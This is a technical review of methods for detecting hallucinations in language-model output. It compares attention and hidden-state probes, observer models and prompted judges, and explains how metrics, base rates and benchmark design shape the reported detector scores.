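For token *i*, which gives weight *α*ᵢⱼ to token *j*, the outgoing entropy is

> *γ*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ log *α*ᵢⱼ ÷ log *i*

If the fourth token in a sequence gives a weight of 0.25 to each of four tokens, its outgoing entropy is 1. If it gives 0.97 to one of them and 0.01 to each of the others, the value is 0.12. Ogasa and Arase expected attention to become lopsided around hallucinations, but they trained a classifier to find the pattern. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the classifier gets 3,072 numbers for each token. Its last layer, a *conditional random field* (CRF), chooses the most probable sequence of labels as a whole instead of labelling each token separately.

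On RAGTruth, the best versions had a token-level F1 of 55.3 on descriptions of structured data and 44.5 on summaries. The same Llama model, fine-tuned to write out the hallucinated passages, scored 50.4 and 41.6. The fine-tuned model did better on answers to questions, with 59.7 against 56.3.

### A separate model as observer

Llama-3-8B did not write any of the RAGTruth responses. It was used as an *observer*, a separate model that processes the source and the finished response. A small classifier then takes the observer's internal states as input.

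An observer model's internal states depend only on the text it receives. If the generator gave "Leeds" a probability of 26% and "Bradford" 25%, no observer can recover that near-tie from the finished sentence. Because the detector measures how a different model represents the text, it is a black-box method with respect to the generator. Belikova and Rykov note that uncertainty estimates generally need the original generator's probabilities, while some detectors based on hidden states can use another model's states. This fits the results in *SelfCheckGPT*, where LLaMA's token probabilities were a poor substitute for GPT-3's own. The advantage of using an observer is that one probe can check text from many generators, including closed ones.

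In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to the hidden states of Gemma 2 models at the final full stop of a text. The probes had F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news summaries into which a language model had inserted errors. On stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald character going for a haircut, F1 fell to 0.75. The near-perfect scores on news may be partly due to the style of the inserted errors.

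Rathmayr and colleagues used natural errors. They trained probes on 15,090 RAGTruth responses and tested them on 2,700 others, written by six generators. AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894 across four observers. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728.

The researchers conclude that the hidden states carry information missing from the verdicts. However, the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples and the prompted observers on none, so training could explain much of the gap. LettuceDetect is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same labels. Its larger version had an AUROC of 0.864, only slightly lower than the probes, and a higher F1 at the default threshold (0.792, against 0.763 for the best probe). The two kinds of detector make partly different mistakes, and averaging their scores gave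 an AUROC of 0.924 and an F1 of 0.820.

### Comparing an observer with the generator's own states

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tested whether an observer can locate the start of a hallucination better than a probe on the generator. They labelled each token as outside a hallucination, the first token of one, or a continuation. From each model, they took the activations of the five attention modules and five feed-forward modules where hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens differed most on average. They trained five classifiers on these activations, ranging from a simple network that classifies each token separately to a BERT encoder with a CRF.

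The test texts came from SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) and TinyLlama (1.1 billion), which answered PsiloQA questions, and Mistral-7B, which answered RAGTruth questions. First tokens are rare, making up 265 of 10,985 test tokens in SmolLM2's answers and 57 of 11,914 in Mistral's. The main measure was therefore the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random detector's PR-AUC equals the share of first tokens in the data.

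Gupta and Buscaldi rebuilt Ogasa and Arase's attention method as a baseline. Using SmolLM2's own internals, it had a PR-AUC of 0.371, about the same as the 0.362 of their BERT classifier. Random guessing would give 0.024. With Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) as the observer, the attention method rose to 0.407 and Gupta and Buscaldi's own method to 0.471.

Gemma 2 is more capable than SmolLM2, which could explain the gain. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore also had SmolLM2 observe the much larger Mistral-7B.

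| Classifier | Mistral's own states | SmolLM2 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Random guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The observer did better than Mistral's own states with the three classifiers that use a CRF and worse with the other two. In training those three, the researchers boosted the scores for rare first tokens in the observer runs but not in Mistral's own. The observer's best result was 0.021 higher than Mistral's, but that lead is based on 57 tokens and a single training run. By F1, Mistral's own states did slightly better, at 0.28 against 0.27 for SmolLM2. Gemma 2, also smaller than Mistral, reached 0.35.

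The choice of layers also complicates the comparison. When Gupta and Buscaldi picked modules at random, the best F1 from SmolLM2's own states rose from 0.35 to 0.44, higher than the 0.41 that Qwen-1.5B reached as an observer with carefully chosen modules. They did not repeat the observer tests with random modules. An observer can probably match the generator's own states, but the study does not establish that it works better.

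Tan and colleagues made a similar comparison on whole answers, probing self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions with no source supplied. The generator's own states gave an AUROC of 0.825, Llama-3.2-3B as observer gave 0.813, and Llama-3.1-70B gave 0.874. Combining Llama-3.1-70B's score with the generator's raised the AUROC only to 0.879. A large observer probably helps because it has learned more facts and makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B shared only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Size matters less when the source is available. In Rathmayr and colleagues' test, an observer with 14 billion parameters was only 0.015 better than one with 3 billion.

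### Internal signals in long answers

Researchers often justify these methods by arguing that a model's internal states reveal errors that aren't apparent from its text. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on long answers by Llama-3-8B in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*. They split the answers into claims, labelled each claim with the help of Google searches, and compared 223 correct claims with 223 hallucinated ones.

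Neither token probability nor entropy separated correct claims from incorrect ones better than chance. Using only the least certain tokens, or only those that name people, places and other entities, did not help. Qin and colleagues suggest that these measures reflect how predictable the wording is, and a true claim can have unusual wording. In *SelfCheckGPT*, however, GPT-3's probabilities were moderately successful. The data may explain the difference, since GPT-3 invented some passages almost entirely, while over 90% of the Llama claims were correct before the team balanced the groups.

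A probe on hidden states did much better than output probability and entropy, which are the "internal states" that the paper's abstract calls insufficient. The table gives balanced accuracy on a larger set of claims, with Llama-3-8B as both generator and detector.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask for the probability that the claim is true | 53.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT with 20 new answers | 69.1% |
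| Ask whether the claim is true or false | 69.9% |
| Probe on hidden states | 74.4% |
| Ask for reasoning, then true or false | 74.9% |
| Fine-tune the model to answer true or false | 76.1% |
| RATE-FT | 79.6% |

RATE-FT, the team's own method, extends ordinary fine-tuning by also training the model to write a reason after each verdict and to answer a question about the claim. For "The clinic treated 241 patients in March", the extra example would ask how many patients the clinic treated and give 214 as the answer. The score was 77.5% without the questions and 77.9% without the reasons. In use, the detector can stop after the one-word verdict, so the reasons require no extra computation.

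These results give little support to the idea that a model's internal states are especially useful for detecting hallucinations. The probe did no better than asking the model to reason first, and fine-tuning on the same labels did slightly better than the probe. The probe also used states from when Llama processed each claim afresh, rather than from when it wrote the original answer. Training on labels seems to matter more than access to internal states, but some labels are probably wrong because Llama itself judged the search results.

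The probe also lost its advantage when Qin and colleagues trained it on these claims and tested it on biographies. It scored 71.1%, slightly below the 72.3% from asking the untrained model whether each claim was true. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 74.7%.

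## How detector scores are computed

The studies above rate detectors with several scores. Each score measures something different, so the same detector output can do well on one and poorly on another.

### Scores for whole responses

For a detector that gives each response a yes-or-no verdict, balanced accuracy combines recall with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound responses that it flags by mistake:

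> balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of responses with errors that the detector flags, and the share of responses without errors that it passes. Each rate is calculated within one group, so balanced accuracy does not depend on how many of the test responses contain errors. F1 does, because it uses precision, which is calculated from flagged responses in both groups. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that checked 1,000 responses containing 83 violations.

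| | Violations flagged (of 83) | Sound responses flagged (of 917) | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Judge B has a higher F1 score, but Judge A has a higher balanced accuracy. If half of the responses had been violations and both judges had kept the same rates, Judge A would also have had a higher F1 score, 0.80 compared with 0.69.

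Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing a judge that will compare generators. If a generator hallucinates in a share *x* of its responses, the share that the judge flags is

> recall × *x* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *x*)

At its recall and false-alarm rate, Judge A would flag 21% of responses from a generator that hallucinates in 10% of them, and 27% from one that hallucinates in 20%. The measured gap is therefore 6 points, while the real gap is 10. The measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by recall minus the false-alarm rate, a quantity called *Youden's J*, which is 0.61 for Judge A and 0.49 for Judge B. Balanced accuracy equals (*J* + 1) ÷ 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as *J*.

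The team also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. In 75% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best. For F1, the figure was 62%. The simulation drew the judges' rates evenly from 0 to 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and the difference between the two metrics might be smaller for realistic judges. Someone who has to check every flag by hand might still prefer Judge B, because 41% of its flags are right, compared with 32% of Judge A's.

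AUROC applies to detectors that return a number instead of a verdict. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated responses scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated response with a sound one, and the hallucinated response scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector divided every score by ten, its AUROC would still be 0.83, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. A high AUROC means that a good threshold probably exists, but the user still has to find it.

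Like balanced accuracy, AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, but *average precision*, which Rykov and colleagues report for marked characters, does. It is the mean of the precision values at each hallucinated item when items are ranked from highest score to lowest. In the example, the precision is 1 ÷ 1 at the first hallucinated response and 2 ÷ 3 at the second, so the average is also 0.83. If there were ten sound responses at each of the three scores instead of one, the AUROC would not change, but the second precision would fall to 2 ÷ 12 and the average to 0.58.

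### Thresholds and base rates

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Collot and colleagues advise choosing the threshold with the highest *J*, using labelled examples separate from the test set. *J* is recall minus the false-alarm rate, so a one-point change in either counts equally. When hallucinations are rare, however, a one-point change in the false-alarm rate affects far more responses than a one-point change in recall.

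The *base rate* is the share of responses that contain an error. Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate checks 1,000 responses with a base rate of 4%.

1. Errors occur in 40 responses, and the detector flags 36 of them.
2. The other 960 responses are sound, and the detector flags 96 of them.
3. Of the 132 flags, 36 are right, which is 27%.

In general, if *r* is recall, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *π* is the base rate, then

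> precision = *rπ* ÷ (*rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

The same detector would produce these results at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 69% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 4% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, with the same recall, for 90% of its flags to be right at a base rate of 4%. A higher threshold can help even if it lowers recall somewhat. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and recall to 70%, about 74% of the flags would be right.

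Benchmarks often contain many more errors than ordinary text. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested citation checkers on a set in which about 54% of the references were invented or wrong. They consider a rate of 2% realistic for conference submissions. The table gives results for three of the language models they tested without search tools, including precision at both base rates.

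| Model | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 on the benchmark | Precision on the benchmark | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 0.63 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 0.89 | 87% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 0.73 | 61% | 3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher F1 than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the benchmark, but when 2% of references are faulty, Gemini's flags are right about six times as often as DeepSeek's. However, Gemini misses more than half of the faulty references. Kim and colleagues argue that whether a conference can use a checker depends largely on its false-alarm rate, because a person has to examine every flag. Newer models may do better.

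Base rates also distort comparisons between tasks. In Niu and colleagues' test, GPT-4-turbo flagged nearly every hallucinated response in both business descriptions and news summaries, yet its F1 was 78 on the descriptions and 48 on the summaries. Across the whole corpus, 69% of the descriptions and 30% of the summaries contain a hallucination. At those rates, a detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 81 on the descriptions and 46 on the summaries, so the difference in base rates can account for the whole gap.

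The formula for precision is accurate only if the rates put into it are accurate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a detector whose precision was 1.00 on a dataset with 100% positive items, 0.91 on one with 82%, and 0.183 on one with 10.5%. The formula predicted 0.177 for the third dataset from that dataset's rates. A detector's false-alarm rate can also change. GPT-5.1's rose from 41% to 76% when Kim and colleagues tested it on references to more recent papers. A user therefore needs a labelled sample of their own text to estimate how many flags will be correct.

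### Scores for marked words

Scoring the words a detector marks requires a rule for comparing them with the words marked in the reference. In the clinic text, for example, the marked words might be "in Leeds" and "241" in the reference, but "Leeds" and "241 patients" in the detector's output.

- **Exact-span F1** counts a span as right only if its start and end both match the reference. Neither of the detector's spans qualifies, so the score is 0.
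- **Word F1** compares the marked words without regard to spans. The reference marks "in", "Leeds" and "241". The detector marks "Leeds", "241" and "patients". They share two words, so precision and recall are both 2 ÷ 3, and F1 is 0.67.
- **Word overlap**, or *intersection over union* (IoU), applies the overlap measure used for PsiloQA to words instead of characters. Two shared words out of four marked ones give 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.
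- **Containment F1** accepts a detector's span if it lies wholly inside a reference span. "Leeds" does and "241 patients" does not, so precision is 1 ÷ 2. Recall is the share of reference spans that contain a whole detector span. "In Leeds" does and "241" does not, so recall is also 1 ÷ 2, and F1 is 0.5.

If we count characters instead of words, including spaces, the reference marks 11 characters, the detector marks 17, and they share 8. F1 falls to 0.57 and IoU to 0.40, mainly because the detector wrongly marks "patients", which is a long word.

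Some benchmarks use looser or stricter rules for matching spans. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of errors in scientific peer reviews, reports both exact-span F1 and a version that accepts any span sharing at least one token with the reference. The detector would score 1 on the clinic text under the looser rule. *ToolHACE* (2026), which covers responses based on the output of software tools, pairs each detected span with a reference span and requires an IoU of 0.75. Neither of the detector's spans reaches that threshold, so it would score 0. *ToolHACE* also scores detection at the level of the whole response, where the detector would be correct.

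As Huang and Lane note, F1 and IoU rank different markings of the same text in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). However, the order can change when scores are averaged over several texts. For example, a detector with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two texts has a lower average IoU than a detector with 1 on the first text and 0.05 on the second (0.5 versus 0.53), but a higher average F1 (0.67 versus 0.55).

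### The same markings under different rules

The metric is one of several choices that affect a detector's score. In their October 2026 study *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov write the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* as *S*(*d*; *B*). In plain words, the calculation is:

1. Run the detector on each example in the benchmark.
2. Convert its output to the form that the benchmark uses, for instance by applying a threshold or by combining verdicts on claims into one for the response.
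3. Compare the result with the reference label, using the benchmark's metric.
4. Average over the examples.

The benchmark also determines which texts the test contains, whether their errors are natural, provoked or inserted, the unit of labelling, the available labels, and the rules for annotators. Changing any of these can change *S* even if the detector stays the same. If the annotators' rules allowed additions that the source does not contradict, the reference for the clinic text would mark only "241", and the detector's word F1 would fall from 0.67 to 0.5. Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only when these choices are similar enough.

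They then tested how much the choice of metric and the amount of text marked in the reference affect a detector's score, using the 154 English test texts of Mu-SHROOM. This dataset keeps each annotator's marks separate, with about 11 sets of marks per text. They treated each annotator's marks in turn as a detector's output and built two references from the other annotators' marks. The *majority* reference contains the characters that more than half of the other annotators marked, and the *union* reference contains every character that any of them marked.

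| Score | Against the majority | Against the union | One character per reference span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Character IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 | 0.031 |
| DetEval-1D | 0.574 | 0.239 | 0.014 |
| CLEval-1D | 0.626 | 0.559 | 0.057 |
| Containment F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

DetEval-1D and CLEval-1D are adapted from scores for software that finds text in images. Both allow for one span being split into several, or several being merged into one. DetEval-1D also requires the marks to cover at least 80% of a reference span, which explains why it falls steeply against the wider reference.

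As more annotators contribute to a union reference, exact-span F1 falls and containment F1 rises. The union stretches to the widest boundaries that anyone chose, so fewer marks match it exactly and more fall inside it. Suppose one annotator marks "Leeds", and of three others, two mark "Leeds" and one marks "in Leeds". The majority reference from those three is "Leeds" and the union is "in Leeds". The first annotator's mark lies inside both references but exactly matches only the majority.

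Such differences in width are common. In 22% of 6,280 pairs of differing, non-empty sets of marks, both sets had the same number of spans and one set lay inside the other. If a person's exact-span score against the majority of other people is only 0.288, a detector that scores 0.3 on the same texts may be marking errors about as consistently as a person does.

The last column of the table shows the main weakness of containment F1, a metric that Belikova and Rykov propose. They marked a single character inside each reference span. On the clinic text, that could mean marking only the "L" of "Leeds" and the "2" of "241". These marks covered an average of 3.1% of the reference characters but got a perfect containment score. The researchers therefore recommend reporting containment with character F1 or IoU, which show how much of each error the detector marked.

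The experiment used human annotations in place of a detector's output. It shows that the choice of metric can greatly change a score, but it does not show how often that choice changes which of two real detectors scores higher.

### Texts without errors

If a text contains no errors and the detector marks nothing, F1 is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. Huang and Lane score an error-free text 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything, which allows these texts to be included in an average over all texts. Another approach is to pool the words of all the texts and compute a single F1. False alarms in error-free texts then lower the score, but correctly leaving those texts unmarked does not raise it.

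Suppose a test has ten texts, seven of them sound. The other three contain four wrong words each, and in each of these the detector marks four words, two of them correctly. It also marks four words in one of the sound texts. Its F1 can then be any of the following:

- **Average over all ten texts:** (6 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.75
- **Average over the three texts with errors:** 0.50
- **All words pooled:** 6 hits, 10 false alarms and 6 misses give 12 ÷ 28 = 0.43

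This choice probably explains why two published results for Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth differ so much. Niu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.58 on answers to questions and 0.39 on summaries, while Huang and Lane report 0.87 and 0.84 on almost the same responses. Niu and colleagues' F1 is the harmonic mean of their overall precision and recall, which suggests that they pooled the texts. They also scored characters instead of words, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

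About 70% of the answers and summaries in RAGTruth contain no hallucination, so a detector that never marked anything would score about 0.7 by Huang and Lane's method and 0 by pooling. Scoring texts with and without hallucinations separately, as Min and colleagues do for TokenHD, prevents the hallucination-free texts from inflating the score.

### Averages over texts and tasks

Researchers call an average of separate scores a *macro* average and a score computed from pooled counts a *micro* average. Papers take macro averages over different things: texts in Belikova and Rykov's experiment, types of error in *HalluPeer*, and the hallucinated and sound classes in *ToolHACE*'s scores for whole responses. In Belikova and Rykov's experiment, the macro average of character IoU fell from 0.561 to 0.462 when the reference widened, while the micro average rose slightly, from 0.455 to 0.461.

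The weighting of tasks can reverse a ranking of detectors. Huang and Lane's overall score weights their six tasks equally, although summaries make up 56% of the texts and biographies only 2%. The table compares that score with an average, calculated from their per-task results, that weights each text equally.

| Detector | Each task counts equally | Each text counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.52 | 0.53 |
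| GPT-5-mini with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LettuceDetect (larger version) | 0.48 | 0.56 |

LettuceDetect moves from last place to first because it scores highest of the three on summaries and lowest on biographies. The average that weights tasks equally suits someone who wants one detector for many kinds of text, while the other mostly reflects performance on summaries.

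## Label errors and transfer to new tasks

A detector's benchmark score predicts its performance on other text only if the benchmark's labels are mostly right and the other text contains similar errors at a similar rate. Several teams have found that these conditions often aren't met.

### Natural, elicited and inserted errors

Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by how the errors got into them. Natural errors are those that generators make while doing an ordinary task. Elicited, or semi-natural, errors are those that benchmark builders provoke by making a mistake more likely. Inserted, or synthetic, errors are those that builders write into the text directly. A builder could get the "241" in the clinic text in any of these ways.

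| Kind of error | How a builder could obtain "241" |
|---|---|
| Natural | Give a generator the clinic's record, ask for a summary, and have people mark the mistakes |
| Elicited | Ask how many patients the clinic treated without supplying the record, then compare the guess with it |
| Inserted | Take a correct summary and change "214" to "241" |

Natural errors are the best guide to performance in real use, because nobody chose in advance which errors would occur. However, people have to find and label them, and the labeled examples become outdated as generators improve.

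Elicited errors are also a model's own mistakes, but the method of eliciting them favours one kind. A high score on PsiloQA, for example, is mainly evidence that a detector catches wrong guesses. HaluEval-Wild consists of real user questions that its builders selected because they were likely to cause errors, so it overstates how often ordinary questions cause them.

Inserted errors are better evidence of a detector's weaknesses than of its strengths. A detector that misses a changed number in an otherwise untouched summary will probably miss natural errors of that sort too. But if it catches the number, it may have reacted to an odd choice of words or another trace of the editing.

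*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on deliberate and natural errors. For HaluEval, GPT-3.5 was asked to write wrong answers. The answers in RAGTruth and in TRIVIA+, the team's own benchmark, contain natural errors. The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on the training portion of each benchmark and tested each resulting model on that same benchmark. The table gives F1, followed by balanced accuracy calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

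| Detector | HaluEval (inserted) | RAGTruth answers (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.996 / 99.6% | 0.671 / 81% | 0.663 / 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.825 / 82% | 0.617 / 83% | 0.694 / 77% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 / 87% | 0.346 / 59% | 0.675 / 75% |

F1 exaggerates the contrast, because half of the HaluEval answers contain a hallucination, compared with about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers and 35% of those in TRIVIA+. By balanced accuracy, the judge did as well on RAGTruth as on HaluEval. The fine-tuned model still did worse on natural errors, where it was wrong about a fifth to a quarter of the time, than on HaluEval, where it was nearly perfect. This gap is more likely due to the recognisable style of answers written to be wrong than to HaluEval's larger number of training examples.

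Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a good benchmark should have: natural errors, test labels that people have checked, long sources, training labels with realistic mistakes, both contradicted and unsupported statements, several generators, and several subject areas. None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed has all seven. TRIVIA+, which they built to fit the list, does.

Its sources average 9,300 characters, about seven times as long as those for the RAGTruth answers. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on sources with fewer than 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those with more than 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Different rates of label errors at different lengths could account for part of these drops.

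TRIVIA+ includes only questions on which one generator's answer shared few words with the reference answer, a filter used to get enough errors within budget. The errors are natural, but the filter produced the 35% error rate, so the dataset isn't a sample of ordinary use either.

### The same detectors on six tasks

SHAM-Bench, which Huang and Lane released in October 2026, measures transfer more directly. They combined nine test sets from six human-annotated collections, 6,461 examples in all, and converted them to a common format with a question, a source, a response and its hallucinated spans. The six tasks are open questions, questions about a supplied passage, descriptions of structured data, biographies, summaries and translations. The open questions and biographies had no source, so GPT-5 retrieved evidence for them.

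They ran seven detectors. MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences, while the other five mark words. The table gives the F1 of those five on four of the test sets and the standard deviation of their scores across the six tasks.

| Detector | RAGTruth answers | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Mu-SHROOM answers | Spread across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.435 | 0.19 |
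| LettuceDetect-large | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.463 | 0.21 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.463 | 0.15 |
| Encoder trained on PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.556 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5-mini with a prompt | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.642 | 0.07 |

The Llama model leads GPT-5-mini by 0.26 on answers from the corpus it was trained on, but trails it by 0.06 on FaithBench and by 0.21 on Mu-SHROOM. LettuceDetect-large, trained on the same corpus, shows the same pattern. GPT-5-mini has the smallest spread of the seven detectors. It also has the highest average, 0.691 against 0.638 for the next best, when Huang and Lane score sentences instead of words.

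The drop from 0.865 to 0.323 is a poor measure of how much ability the Llama model loses, because when most texts are error-free, Huang and Lane's scoring favours detectors that mark little. On the RAGTruth test answers, a detector that marked nothing would score about 0.82. The Llama model scores barely above that, and GPT-5-mini scores well below it. Comparing two detectors on the same texts is safer than comparing one detector across test sets.

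FAVA illustrates the same problem. Its score of 0.761 on RAGTruth summaries is weak evidence of transfer because most of those summaries contain no error. It scored only 0.235 on FAVABench, a set of natural responses that its own developers collected and annotated, possibly because it was trained on inserted errors.

FaithBench contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles. It is hard because its builders chose articles whose summaries detectors disagreed about. When two detectors disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so this selection pulls their average accuracy towards 50%. The detectors that Bao and colleagues tested scored around 50%, and they warn that rankings on FaithBench do not reflect rankings on summaries in general. Later judges have done much better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy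 of 84.0% on FaithBench for OpenAI's o3-mini, using a prompting method called FaithJudge. A score near 50% on FaithBench therefore partly reflects which detectors the builders used to choose the articles.

#### Detectors that use repeated answers or internal states

Huang and Lane did not test detectors that resample the generator or read a model's internals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods, mostly of these two kinds, on 17 datasets that include maths, code and calls to software tools. Four small and medium-sized open models wrote the responses.

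No family of methods was best in every setting, and the performance of individual methods varied widely. With Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.81 on maths and 0.53, close to chance, on science problems. The SAPLMA probe reached 0.93 on tool calls and 0.67 on summaries. Performance also varied with the generator, as a probe that estimates semantic entropy from a single answer scored 0.81 on questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.66 on those answered by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

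These figures probably overstate how well trained probes would do on a new task. *OpenHalDet* split every dataset into training, validation and test portions, so probes always trained on examples of the task they were tested on. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) suggests that incidental features of RAGTruth may correlate with its labels, which is one reason a probe might fail without such examples. For example, the business descriptions in RAGTruth contain hallucinations more than twice as often as the news summaries do. Recognising a restaurant record in the prompt would therefore help a probe on RAGTruth but not on a dataset of summaries.

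### Detectors reproduce the error rate of their training data

The PsiloQA encoder scored 0.072 on RAGTruth answers because it flagged something in nearly every error-free answer. If 82% of the answers are error-free and each of those earns a full point when left unmarked, the encoder left at most 9% of the error-free answers unmarked. Huang and Lane attribute this to its training data, in which 96% of the examples contain a hallucination. The Llama model has the opposite bias. Few words in the RAGTruth summaries it trained on are labeled as hallucinations, and it marks too little on FaithBench and on Zhou and colleagues' summaries, where errors are more common.

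Training rewards a detector for predicting the probability of an error in data like its training data. By Bayes' rule, that probability combines what the text shows with how common errors were to begin with:

> odds of an error given the text = strength of the evidence × odds of an error before reading the text

The strength of the evidence in an answer is how many times more likely such an answer is among those with errors than among those without. Suppose a detector that judges whole answers trains on data in which 96% of answers contain errors. The starting odds of an error are 96 to 4, or 24 to 1. If the detector then gives an answer a 0.99 probability of containing an error, the odds are 99 to 1, so the evidence in the text raised them by a factor of only about 4. In the RAGTruth test set, 18% of answers contain errors, so the starting odds are 18 to 82, or 0.22 to 1. The same evidence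 raises them to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 0.48, so the answer is slightly more likely to be free of errors than not.

A user who knows the error rate in their own text can make this correction without retraining, if the errors otherwise resemble those in the training data. The calculation is less straightforward for an encoder that labels words, but the bias is in the same direction. Huang and Lane point out that balancing sound and hallucinated examples does not solve the problem, because real text is seldom balanced. They recommend training data that covers rare kinds of error and either matches the error rate expected in use or models it explicitly.

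### Code and tool output

Detectors trained on prose face a bigger change when the text to check is a program. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, built 74,285 new examples from code, the output of developers' tools, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia. The code examples come from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub and the fixes that developers made. The team produced them as follows:

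1. Take the developers' fix as a correct answer, and have a language model shorten the problem report into a request.
2. For about half of the examples, ask a second model, Gemma 4 31B, for a small replacement that introduces an error, such as a call to a function that does not exist.
3. Apply the replacement with a program, which records the exact position of the changed characters.
4. Discard the attempt if the replacement covers too much of the answer, or if the invented name already appears in the evidence.

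About half of the attempts passed these checks. The team also expanded the evidence to include definitions of the functions that the correct answer uses. Without them, a detector could not distinguish an invented function from a real one that is missing from the evidence.

The table gives results on 2,015 code answers, scored by marked characters.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
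| LettuceDetect-large | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b with a prompt | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) with a prompt | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| New encoder (307 million parameters) | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| New generative detector (2 billion parameters) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The prompted judges found many of the errors but also raised many false alarms. A correct fix consists largely of new code, which the judges often flagged as unsupported because it did not appear in the source. Unlike a summary, a fix is supposed to change the source, so the detector has to check whether the request calls for the change and whether the functions it uses exist. The same gpt-oss-120b model, with a more general prompt, scored 0.67 on software documentation and 0.66 on Wikipedia text, but 0.18 on code.

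Detectors that judge whole answers failed in the same way. According to the new detector's model card, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, MiniCheck flagged every code answer, which gave it an F1 of 0.67 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%.

The comparison favours the winner because Kovács and colleagues trained both new detectors on 16,319 code examples produced by the same procedure as the test. The test uses software projects that are absent from the training data, but Gemma wrote the errors in both the training and test data, so the detectors could have learned patterns specific to Gemma's errors. LettuceDetect-large was trained only on prose and much shorter inputs, and the judges had no training for the task. The judges were also open-weight models, so the result does not cover the strongest commercial models.

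The new detector's F1 was 0.87 on software documentation and 0.82 on Wikipedia text with inserted errors, but 0.73 on PsiloQA's elicited errors and 0.57 on RAGTruth's natural ones. These scores suggest that inserted errors are easier to detect, although part of the decline comes from the lower share of hallucinated text in RAGTruth. LettuceDetect-large had already reached 0.59 on RAGTruth, so the extra training data did not make the new detector better at locating natural errors in prose. The 0.60 on code is good evidence that training on code matters, but a coding assistant's own mistakes might be harder to find.

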